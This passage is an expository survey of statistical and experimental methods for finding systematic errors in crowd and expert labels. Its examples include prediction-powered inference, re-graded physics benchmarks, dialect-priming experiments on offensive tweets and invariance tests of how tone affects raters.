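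Bad crowd labels can make the corrected interval wider than one computed from the expert labels alone. If half the answers are true and the crowd's errors go equally in both directions, s² equals the share of items on which crowd and experts differ, while the variance of the expert labels is 0.25. The corrected interval is therefore wider once the crowd is wrong on more than a quarter of items. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by using the data to set a weight that reduces the crowd's influence when its labels are poor.

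*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning such a study. Using cheap labels reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between cheap and expert labels. In the example R² is 0.59, so with the best weight the company needs about 59% fewer expert labels than it would without the crowd.

The company now has a good estimate of its average, but the individual labels have not been repaired. About 2,400 of the 20,000 labels are wrong, and the experts have identified 36 of them. A developer who wants to train a model on the labels can treat the audit as a warning, but fixing the problem requires relabeling or changing how the crowd works.

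### Correcting comparisons

People often want to compare groups of items, for example to learn whether long answers are true more often than short ones. The simulation by Fang and colleagues, described earlier, showed that an error that raises every score by the same amount does not change such a comparison. But if raters overrate long answers in particular, the comparison is wrong, and subtracting one overall bias does not fix it.

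Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, show that even accurate labels can cause this problem. In their simulation, the cheap labels were 90% accurate, yet an analyst who used them uncorrected in a regression got 95% intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their method, *design-based supervised learning*, trains a model on the expert-labelled items to predict what an expert would say, then gives every item the value

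Ỹ = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

where g is the prediction, Y the expert's label, R is 1 if an expert labelled the item and 0 if not, and π is the item's known probability of selection. The values go into the regression in place of labels. The correction holds even if the prediction model is poor, provided that the analyst knows π and it is never zero. A badly chosen model only widens the intervals.

The values can fall far outside the range of the labels. If 300 of 20,000 items are selected, π is 0.015. If the model then predicts 0.84 for answers that the crowd approved and an expert rejects one of them, that answer receives a value of about −55. Such values average out over a regression, but they can't serve as labels for particular answers.

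Chew and Williams extend the method to projects where ordinary coders label the sample and experts rule on only part of it. They simulated 50,000 items, some of which were hard for both humans and machines. Two coders labelled 10% of the items, and an expert ruled on 10–25% of those. When the analyst treated the coders' majority vote as correct, the estimated slope was far too low and the 95% intervals never contained the true value, because the hard items misled both coders. Using the expert's rulings removed the bias, and the intervals then contained the true value 94–96% of the time. Where the coders' labels helped to predict the expert's ruling, also using those labels reduced the typical error by 10% or more.

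Existing expert labels on other items of the same kind can also help. In *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers’ Biases*, Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky train a separate model to imitate each rater, run all the models on a pool of items with expert labels, and rank the raters by how unequally their models treat two groups of people. The raters need not have seen any item in the pool. They tested the method in simulations, and its guarantee depends on each model having the right form to capture its rater's judgment. Because the method ranks raters against one another, they would tie if they were all equally biased.

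### Faults too rare for the sample

If experts check 300 randomly chosen items and find no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 300 correct items is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In a collection of 20,000 items, a 1% error rate would mean 200 wrong labels.

Rare faults are also hard to recognise when they turn up in the sample. If a misconception affects 2% of items and misleads the crowd every time, the sample will contain about six cases. The analyst has to notice that the six have something in common, and the 95% interval for the misconception's frequency runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. A fault that affects 0.2% of items (40 answers in 20,000) has a 55% chance of not appearing in the sample.

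A larger sample takes a lot of expert time. Finding 60 cases of the 2% fault requires about 3,000 items, which would take 500 hours if two experts each spent five minutes on every item. A stratified sample takes much less time if the analyst can name the risky group in advance, such as claims about what astronauts can see, and draw extra items from it. But this only works if somebody already suspects the error.

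### Re-grading physics benchmarks

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues present a large expert check of test questions for AI systems. Faculty members and graduate researchers re-examined six physics benchmarks. The labels are reference answers, many of which came from physicists rather than crowd workers.

For CritPt, the researchers found specialists to review 56 of the 70 research-level challenges. Each specialist outlined an approach before reading any solution. The official answers were not public, so the specialists derived their own. They found faults in 21 of the 56 challenges, repaired 19 and dropped two. The 56 were not a random sample, because the selection depended on which experts were available. The fault rate for the full set is between 30%, if all 14 unreviewed challenges are sound, and 50%, if all are faulty. In CMT-Benchmark,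 which has 50 questions on condensed matter theory, reviewers checked every question and found faults in 30.

Many of the faults are in the questions, which omit information needed to determine the answer. One CritPt challenge asked for the lowest energy of a model magnet without saying which of two common spin conventions it used, and these give energies that differ by a factor of four. The label is wrong only for people who assume a different convention from the question's writer.

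GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 32.3% on the 70 original challenges and 87.5% on the 54 that the reviewers kept. Repairing the questions explains little of that rise, because the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed challenges with their original wording when the researchers used their own reference answers and grading. Some of the new reference answers may contain the same mistakes as the models being graded, because the specialists could use AI tools, although they had to verify the results themselves.

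On the other four benchmarks, the team reviewed only the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a preliminary run. The reviewers attributed 143 failures to the benchmark, 95 to the automatic grader and 12 to the model. In one case the grader had rejected P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal. These counts don't measure how many questions are faulty, because nobody reviewed the 252 questions that the model had passed. Those would include any question where the model gave the same wrong answer as the reference. Reviews of the document collection RVL-CDIP and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which later sections describe, also found faults.

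### When the experts are wrong

Two experts reviewed 196 of the 250 failed questions and disagreed about the cause on 56, or 29%. In 34 of these cases, one blamed the question and the other the grader, so the model was not at fault either way. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model had made an error. A third review settled every case. The reviewers saw the reference answer, the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, so when two of them agreed, both may have followed the preliminary review.

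Experts disagree more when the task leaves room for interpretation. In *SERUM* (2026), five specialists in how people work judged machine-made labels of what a person was doing or intended to do in 180 video frames. The majority accepted 88.3% of the labels, but the specialists' agreement was only 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The 88.3% therefore depends a good deal on who was on the panel. The specialists also judged existing labels rather than choosing their own, and people may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen.

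Low agreement among experts warns the analyst of a problem, but experts who learned from the same textbook or under the same supervisor can agree and still share a mistake, so the previous section's points about agreement apply to them too. The statistical correction does not remove a shared mistake. Chew and Williams define the true label as the one the adjudication procedure would give, and when they simulated biased adjudicators, the corrected estimates carried the same bias. An analyst can reduce the risk by choosing experts with different training, or by using records that do not depend on anyone's judgment, as Kreuter and colleagues did with the registrar's grades.

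Experts may also answer a different question from the crowd. No one is an expert on whether a joke about an accent is offensive unless the target standard specifies whose offence counts. In a preference pair, a chemist may choose the answer with the more careful derivation while the crowd chooses the one it can follow, and both labels are sincere. An analyst could measure that gap with MultiPref, which keeps the specialists' and crowd workers' votes on each pair. Expertise also doesn't guarantee care. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* reports that even experts can use shortcuts when judging citation quality.

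### Asking raters to defend their labels

One way to address these doubts is to collect the raters' reasons and check whether they are valid. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* with the 500 sentence pairs mentioned in the first section, which crowd workers had already labelled. Raters decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The four new annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author.

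In the first round, each annotator gave one or more labels per item and explained each in one sentence, producing 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, each annotator judged all of them, including their own, without seeing who had written which. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it later rejects their own explanation. The two rounds took about 41 hours per annotator, or 20 minutes of expert time per item.

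The annotators rejected 221 of their own 1,933 explained labels, and the paper counts errors on 188 of the 500 items. When they judged each other's labels, they rejected labels on 258 items. One item states that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and then that preprints can cost as much as $5. An annotator first called this a contradiction because the text mentions cents. On rereading, the same annotator rejected that label, presumably because a minimum price does not limit the maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so whether the label counts as an error depends on whose judgment is used.

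These figures measure the new annotators' errors, not how often the crowd was wrong. They do not extend to undisputed items, because all 500 pairs came from a collection of items on which the original crowd workers had disagreed. Ordinary adjudication selects items the same way, which is why it misses errors that the workers share.

Chew and colleagues, whose model of label error appeared in the first section, used the second round to ask where the disagreement comes from. Chew and colleagues model the chance that judge k accepts rater i's label on item j as

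log-odds = α + (rater i) + (judge k) + (item j) + (pair i, k)

Each bracket is an adjustment that varies randomly around zero, and the more it varies, the more that source matters. If the raters mostly share one standard and some items are hard, the item term should account for most of the variation. If raters hold stable personal standards, the rater, judge and pair terms should vary widely.

The standard deviations were 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for pairs and 0.13 for raters. A typical label had about a 90% chance of acceptance, which fell to about 76% with a judge one standard deviation stricter than average and rose to 97% with a judge one standard deviation more lenient. The researchers conclude that differences between people explain this task better than a single shared truth. The evidence for that is moderate, because the standard deviation for items is nearly as large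 as the one for judges, and the study estimated the variation between judges from only four people.

The pair term can also have more than one explanation. Some pairs of annotators accept each other's labels more often than their general leniency would predict. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs may interpret the text the same way, but may equally share a bad habit, such as treating sentences with many words in common as equivalent, or have learned from the same guidelines.

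Explanations therefore work well for exposing slips, which raters withdraw on rereading, but much less well when the raters believe the mistake. Four experts who all believe the claim about the Great Wall would each write a coherent explanation and accept the other three.

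## Randomized changes to instructions, framing and context

A *framing experiment* can test for systematic rater errors without relying on experts, who may share the crowd's misconceptions. The researcher keeps the items fixed and randomly assigns raters to different instructions, background information, question orders or pre-filled answers. For example, people who read that an operation has a 90% survival rate choose differently from people who read that it has a 10% mortality rate. If the wording was randomly assigned, the difference can be attributed to it.

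### Setting up the experiment

A researcher first has to guess what might sway the raters. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) offers twelve questions to help, adapted from a checklist for business decisions. Some ask whether raters can see other people's ratings, or whether an early item could become a reference point for later ones. For example, workers judging which products match the search "paella pan" might accept an ordinary saucepan after a run of products unrelated to cooking, though they would reject it among real paella pans. Draws and colleagues also reviewed three years of papers from a crowdsourcing conference and found that such biases could have affected most of the studies, but that researchers rarely checked for them.

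The versions should differ in only one respect. Ghafouri and colleagues give "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" as a bad pair, because the second question adds a criterion. They accept "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" as a good pair, which is debatable, since an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. They estimate that writing 1,000 pairs takes two to four hours of skilled work. That is 7 to 14 seconds per pair, which seems too little time to make such distinctions.

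Each rater should see only one version, because someone who has read two sets of instructions may apply the first while working under the second. All groups label the same items, and each rater gets them in a separate random order. The researcher also checks how many raters quit in each group. If long instructions drive away impatient people, the raters who finish the long version are no longer comparable to those who finish the short one. Comparing the labels from two random halves of one group shows how much labels vary when the instructions are the same.

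### What a difference proves

Suppose raters judge whether tweets are offensive. Let θ be the true share of offensive tweets in the collection, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that raters label offensive under two versions of the instructions. If the truth does not depend on the version, then

|p₁ − p₂| ≤ |p₁ − θ| + |p₂ − θ|

The right-hand side is the sum of the two versions' errors. If the versions differ by t points, that sum is at least t, so at least one error is t/2 or more.

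Suppose the first group calls 60% of the tweets offensive and the second 50%. At least one version must then be off by 5 points or more, and both are off by exactly 5 if the true share is 55%. If the true share is 30%, they are off by 30 and 20 points. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases or show which version is closer to the truth.

Changes can also cancel out in an average, so it helps to compare the versions item by item. If the two majority labels on a yes-or-no question differ, one of them is wrong. If the majority label changes on 10% of items, the two versions' error rates therefore add up to at least 10%, and at least one version is wrong on 5% of items or more. But small panels will disagree on some contested items by chance, and those differences are random error. The split-group comparison shows how many to expect when the instructions stay the same.

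When both versions get the same ratings, the bound is zero, but both groups may still share a false belief, such as the one about the Great Wall. The researcher can test for such a belief by giving one group the missing information, for example an encyclopedia article on what astronauts can see. If approval is 90% without the article and 40% with it, at least one group is off by 25 points or more. But the article could be wrong, as the background account of *The Hobbit* was in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

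### Counting raters, not ratings

The observed difference t comes with sampling error, and analysts easily underestimate it. Suppose each of 100 raters in a group labels 20 tweets, which gives 2,000 ratings. A strict rater tends to be strict throughout, so her ratings resemble one another. Let the correlation between two ratings by the same rater be 0.1, and let each rating have variance σ². By the formula for averages with correlated errors, the mean of one rater's 20 ratings has variance

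σ² × (0.1 + 0.9/20) = 0.145σ²

Averaging over 100 raters divides this variance by 100, to 0.00145σ². An average of about 690 independent ratings would have the same variance (1/0.00145 ≈ 690). Survey statisticians get the same figure by dividing the 2,000 ratings by the *design effect*, 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9.

With shares near 50% and two such groups, an analyst who treats each group's 2,000 ratings as independent would calculate a 95% margin of 3.1 points on the difference, but the correct margin is 5.3 points. A 4-point difference would therefore look like a clear effect when it could easily be chance. Collecting more labels from the same 100 raters helps only a little, because even unlimited ratings from them would be equivalent to at most 1,000 independent ones. Spreading the 2,000 ratings over 200 raters makes them equivalent to about 1,050.

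An analyst can avoid the formula by randomly reassigning raters to the two versions many times, keeping each rater's ratings together, and recording the difference each time. If few of these differences are as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it.

Raters can also resemble one another because they share an employer, region or schedule. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with one label each. If labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured this correlation for preference raters. But a company that gives one set of instructions to one contractor and another set to a second contractor has mostly compared contractors. It should randomize the instructions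 within each contractor.

### Dialect and offensive tweets

The best-known framing experiment on labels for language models concerns African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues first found that several widely used collections of tweets linked markers of the dialect with labels such as "offensive" and "abusive". Models trained on these collections learned the link and labelled tweets in the dialect, and tweets by people who identified as African American, as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets.

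The link alone does not prove that the labels are wrong, because the tweets in the dialect could have contained more insults. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk in which different groups of workers judged the same tweets. The control group saw only the tweet. The *dialect priming* group also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The *race priming* group was prompted to think about the author's likely racial background. All three groups said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

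On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer on "offensive to anyone" for tweets in the dialect was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 in both primed groups. On "offensive to you", race priming lowered the average from 0.33 to 0.25, while dialect priming had no statistically significant effect.

The first question asked whether a tweet could offend anyone. The answer does not depend on what a particular rater has read, so the bound applies, and at least one group's average was off by 5.5 points or more. Sap and colleagues interpret this as the control group misreading the dialect. That is plausible, but workers may also have lowered their scores because a prompt about race made them wary of seeming prejudiced. Comparing the two primed groups does not separate these explanations, since both sets of instructions mentioned race.

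Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Annotators with Attitudes*, that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Priming may therefore affect some raters differently from others, and an average effect can hide the difference.

The layout of an annotation task can also affect the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a task on hate speech and offensive language, each with the questions arranged differently. The share of tweets labelled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, as did the predictions of models trained on the labels. Layout presumably does not change what a tweet means, so at least some of the labels must be wrong.

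### When context is relevant information

A speaker's dialect is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than a screen layout. A word that is an insult in one dialect may be a friendly greeting in another, and a rater who knows the speaker's dialect can better tell which is meant. Someone could therefore object that Sap and colleagues showed only that people judge differently when they know more, not that the raters were biased.

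Whether this undermines the bound depends on the target standard, as with the joke about an accent. If the label should record "offensive to the people addressed", the difference still proves an error, and if the objection is right, the uninformed control group probably made it. If the label should record "offensive to the rater", both groups may be right, because learning about the speaker may change the rater's reaction.

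In that case the bound has to account for a possible change in the true share. If the true shares under the two versions differ by at most d points, the two errors add up to at least t − d, so the larger is at least (t − d)/2. If the observed difference t is 11 points and d is 5, at least one version is off by at least 3 points. If d is 11 or more, the experiment does not show that either version is wrong. The researcher has to justify d from the target standard because it cannot be estimated from the data.

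*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) found that seeing the previous comment in a Wikipedia discussion could make a comment look more toxic or less. In one experiment, about 5% of comments received the opposite label when raters did not see the context. If the target standard is what a comment meant in its conversation, raters who see it alone will make the same errors on those comments.

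A researcher can test whether context improves raters' understanding or only makes them lenient by adding tweets that speakers of the dialect have already judged plainly offensive. If priming lowers the scores on those tweets as much as on the harmless ones, the raters have become more lenient. If it lowers the scores only on the harmless tweets, the raters have understood something they had missed.

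Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training a model on this preference can be defensible. They distinguish it from variation in answers that depends on wording or presentation order, which a model should not learn.

### Pre-filled answers

Many labelling tools show a suggested label and ask the rater to confirm or change it. This saves time, but unsure raters may accept the suggestion, as the specialists in *SERUM* may have done. Raters who accept the same suggestion will agree with each other.

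Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on photographs in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They re-annotated four object detection benchmarks. Workers saw a boxed object with a proposed class, such as "cup", and could confirm the class, choose another or say that they could not tell. At least 11 workers judged each object. For a small set of objects, the researchers also collected labels without proposing a class, then compared the class's share of votes with and without the proposal.

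| Images | Extra votes for the proposed class | After statistical correction |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen objects | +16.8 points | +7.2 points |
| Pascal VOC, everyday objects | +7.0 | +3.2 |
| Cityscapes, street scenes | +6.1 | +5.5 |
| COCO, animals | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| KITTI, street scenes | −1.8 | −1.5 |

For kitchen objects, proposing a class added almost two of 11 votes for it. Penquitt and colleagues accept a class when more than half of the votes support it, so a bowl that 40% of workers would call a cup without prompting could easily be labeled a cup if that class were proposed. They suggest that the effect depends on how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the classes are. Cups and bowls are presumably easier to confuse than the cars and pedestrians in KITTI, where the effect is absent.

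These differences measure the effect of the proposal only to the extent that the workers in the two settings were comparable, which random assignment would ensure. The researchers treat the labels without a proposal as unbiased. This is reasonable, but the experiment alone does not prove it, since a correct proposal can help a worker who would otherwise guess. The bound implies that one of the two settings misstates the average vote share for kitchen objects by at least 8.4 points. The correction, which relies on an earlier statistical method, closes a little over half of the gap for kitchen objects and hardly any of it on Cityscapes.

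Developers who want fast labels can randomize the suggestions with little extra effort. They can hide the suggested label on a random 5% of items, or occasionally suggest a wrong label and see how often raters accept it. The second check is stronger because it directly measures how many errors raters let through.

### Signs of framing effects in existing data

Owners of a finished data set can no longer assign instructions, but they may find raters who judged the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on such repeats. The first three test whether a rater gives the same answer at another time, under another wording, and with the two answers in the opposite order. The fourth tests whether her answers to different items about the same value are consistent. For yes-or-no labels, each of the first three scores is the share of repeated items on which she gives the same answer,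 so someone answering at random scores about 50%. On a 100-point scale, the researchers count answers within 15 points as the same.

They ran only the first two checks, on existing ratings and without random assignment. For the check over time they used PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical answers differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these counts do not measure how common the problem is.

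For the wording check, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a request to a chatbot is. They thought three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words.

| Request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters whose two scores differ by over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
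| Find weaknesses in an app as a security researcher | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Educational background of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

The first two rows show why individual inconsistency and shared error need separate measures. Raters were about equally inconsistent on both requests. On the app request, the changes in their scores between wordings cancelled out, and the averages agree within about one point. On the reactor request, their scores mostly changed in the same direction, so more raters would not have closed the gap. If the two wordings are equivalent, at least one average is off by 7 points or more. However, one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and another reader might see a difference between "ignoring alarms" and "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Rewording a request changes the item, not the instructions, so this test belongs partly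 in the next section.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people. Their figures are hard to reconcile, because the average shift between wordings was 17.7 points, yet only about 13% of participants changed a score by 15 points or more.

Their most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses many verdicts on harm. This result uses another measure. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. Raters below the median on this ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than raters above it.

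Filtering moves the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13 reported in the paper's abstract, because dropping one of two equal halves moves the average by only half the gap between them. The consistency measure is also open to doubt. Requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so some raters counted as inconsistent may have been the more discerning ones. For example, a rater who gives every request about self-harm an 80 counts as consistent, while one who gives a cautious question 20 and a dangerous one 90 does not.

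The 18.6% figure may be the sum of two separate counts. The researchers simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels from the whole pool, the majority label changed on 17 requests when panels came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Together, these are 18.7% of the 150 requests in PluriHarms. If the figure is their sum, filtering out the inconsistent raters would reverse about 11% of the verdicts. Panels of five also disagree by chance on contested requests, and the paper does not report how often two random panels from the whole pool would differ.

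These checks miss raters who misread a criterion consistently. Finding those requires comparing groups of raters, which later sections cover.

### Tired or distressed raters

Working conditions could also push many raters at the same company toward the same error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who spend long periods on distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation.

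A moderate effect on some raters would shift a reward model's scores. If a fraction f of the labels comes from affected raters, and the effect raises their chance of preferring the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53%, which gives the comforting answer a reward lead of 0.12 under the Bradley–Terry formula. The lead is small for one pair, but it would recur wherever such answers compete, and training would then favor them. Testing the reward model against labels from the same raters will not reveal the shift.

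All of these numbers are illustrations. The paper tests no raters or preference data, and its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who do a different job. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot with three versions of one language model, 200 prompts and at least five answers to each prompt, using measures such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. The pilot would examine only what models write. They state that even a positive result could not show that the raters' condition was the cause.

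A framing experiment could test directly whether stress changes raters' judgments. One proposal is to compare raters under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because it could harm the participants. A milder design would use people whose job already includes distressing material. Half of them, chosen at random, would judge a fixed set of ordinary preference pairs before the day's distressing items, and the other half would judge the same pairs afterwards. The difference between the two groups' judgments would estimate the effect of one day's exposure, but not the effect of strain that both groups had built up over months of the same work.

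## Changing features of the item that should not matter

In the previous section, raters scored two requests about a nuclear reactor 15 points apart, although one researcher thought they asked for the same thing in different words. In an *invariance test*, the researcher creates such a pair on purpose by changing a feature of an item that should not affect the correct label. The researcher then shows the two versions to different raters and compares their labels.

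*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), a guide to testing language-processing models, gives the example of changing a place name in a text whose sentiment the model has to judge. The model should give the same answer before and after the change. Testers don't need to know the right answer, so they can run the test on unlabelled text.

The same reasoning works for human raters, but a rater who sees both versions may recognise the second and repeat her earlier answer. Each rater should therefore see only one version, chosen at random. The bound from framing experiments then applies, so if the two versions' labels differ by t points, at least one version's labels are off by t/2 or more.

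### Voices and names

Social psychologists found a way to have the same people rate both versions. In 1960 Lambert, Hodgson, Gardner and Fillenbaum recorded four bilingual men, each reading the same passage of philosophical prose once in English and once in French. Students in Montreal rated all eight voices on traits such as intelligence and dependability, unaware that they were hearing only four men. Nobody had measured the men's intelligence, but each man was equally intelligent in both recordings. Both English and French Canadian students rated the English voices more favourably. Soukup, in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, says that experiments of this *matched-guise* type have become the "methodological bedrock" of research on attitudes to language.

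Preston (1963), in *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices*, worried that a speaker's voice might change with the language, so that the same person really does sound less intelligent in French. Preston therefore recruited speakers who habitually used both languages and assumed that their voices stayed the same. In the study, 172 students rated eight speakers, in English and in French, on 18 traits. When two speakers were of the same sex and spoke the same kind of French, switching the language moved their ratings in opposite directions about as often as in the same direction. The effect of a change can therefore depend heavily on the item, and a test with only a few items may mostly measure their peculiarities.

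Employment researchers run invariance tests by varying applicants' names. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers, randomly assigning each a White-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with White names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with African-American names about 15.

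A name can also suggest more than one trait. Employers might have inferred social class as well as race from the names, but the researchers found little evidence that they did.

### Confident and cautious answers

Changing the tone of an answer is harder than changing a name. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tried it in 2023, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Some answers came from the models' ordinary settings. For the others, the researchers added one of four instructions that the raters never saw:

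- respond in a cautious and uncertain way
- respond authoritatively and persuasively
- use short words and simple language
- use complex language and technical terms

This produced 1,500 answers, which three separate groups of crowd workers judged. One group marked specific errors, another scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and the third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The groups had to be separate because the researchers confirmed that raters score quality differently after marking errors. The third group's ratings showed that the instructions had worked, except that simple answers also came across as less assertive.

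The instructions asked the error markers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers estimated the true error rates by examining 300 answers for each type of error themselves. They concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased, and they knew what they hoped to find. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding answers where the model refused the request.

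| Hidden instruction | Crowd | Researchers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20 |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14 |

The crowd reported errors a little more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, and one-eleventh as often in confident answers. The pattern was similar for statements that misrepresented the request, which the crowd marked in 2.6% of confident answers and the researchers in 19.3%. Complexity had no significant effect on how often the crowd marked factual errors.

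Tone does not explain all the missed errors. Even without any instruction about tone, the crowd missed most of the errors that the researchers found. An invariance test cannot detect mistakes that affect both versions equally.

Confident answers also received slightly higher scores for overall quality, and cautious ones received the lowest. Training a model on such scores may therefore teach it to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of this in Llama 2, which was trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences and sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same quality score. They call the evidence preliminary because the two models also differ in other ways.

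### Answers to somebody else's question

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers checked raters' attention by sometimes pairing a model's answer to the question on the screen with the same model's answer to a different question. Raters gave the mismatched answer a lower score more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

A stray answer is irrelevant but no more likely to be false than a relevant one, since the same model wrote both. Under the instructions, a correct but irrelevant answer should pass on factuality. Raters correctly marked stray answers down for relevance and not for repetition or formatting, but they also rated them less factual and more self-contradictory.

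Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of an answer that influences every later judgment. Raters would share this error, because most form the same poor impression of an answer that ignores the question. Another explanation is that a news summary looks false beside the wrong article. A rater who reads that profits rose, next to an article about a flood, may mark the claim as unsupported. A stricter test would use general facts that anyone can look up, and show the same sentences under the question they answer and under an unrelated one.

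### When the change alters the truth

The cautious instruction changed the content of answers as well as their tone. Models refused 24% of requests with the instruction and 3.5% without it. Given this instruction and a request for a sloe gin recipe, one model said that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead, so its answer contained different facts to get wrong.

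Leaving out the refusals, as the table does, doesn't restore the balance. If models refuse the hard questions first, the remaining cautious answers are to easier questions. The researchers also noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be false. These differences would help explain why cautious answers had a lower rate of real errors. A plain comparison of the crowd's labels would therefore mix the effect of tone with a real difference in accuracy.

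To correct for this, researchers can have experts check a sample of both versions and subtract the real difference in error rates from the difference the crowd reports. For example, the crowd might mark errors in 10% of confident answers and 20% of cautious ones, while experts find errors in 22% and 18%.

| | Confident | Cautious | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 10% | 20% | −10 |
| Experts | 22% | 18% | +4 |
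| Crowd minus experts | −12 | +2 | −14 |

According to the experts, confident answers contain errors 4 points more often, so an unbiased crowd would have marked 4 points more of them. The crowd marked 10 points fewer, so tone accounts for a 14-point shift. Economists call this calculation *difference in differences*:

effect of tone = (crowd, confident − crowd, cautious) − (experts, confident − experts, cautious)

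The experts don't have to catch every error. If they miss 5 percentage points of errors in both versions, the omissions cancel. But if the confident tone also sways the experts, the estimated effect will be too small. Suppose it makes them miss 3 points of errors in confident answers only. The real rate for confident answers is then 25%, and the effect of tone is 17 points, not 14.

The crowd labelled 2,000 answers in each version, and experts checked 300 of each. The 95% interval around the 14 points is about 7 points either way, and most of that uncertainty comes from having only 600 expert labels.

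The crowd's 20% for cautious answers is close to the experts' 18%. As in any expert check, though, only an item-by-item comparison can show whether both groups marked the same answers.

Applying the formula to the 2023 figures gives (2.2 − 7.1) − (24.6 − 12.5), or a shift of 17 points. The published percentages are consistent with 14 factual errors in 57 confident answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. With samples that small, a rough 95% interval runs from about 2 to 32 points, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not. The models also date from 2023, and a crowd may be better or worse at spotting errors made by newer ones.

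### Rewriting twice

Instead of generating new answers, researchers can ask a language model to rewrite an existing one and change a single feature. This keeps the two versions more alike, but the model usually changes other things too, such as spelling or grammar. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that people tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had improved, especially for clarity and excitement, although for many texts they preferred the human original or had no clear preference. If raters prefer an answer that was rewritten to sound more confident, they may be responding to the polish rather than the confidence.

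Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice and ignoring the original. A language model rewrites the answer to change the feature, then rewrites the result to change it back. The comparison is between the two rewritten texts, which have both had the same polish. For an answer y that has the feature, the estimated effect on its score R is

effect = R(rewrite of the rewrite, feature restored) − R(rewrite, feature removed)

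For an answer that lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The average over all answers estimates the feature's effect.

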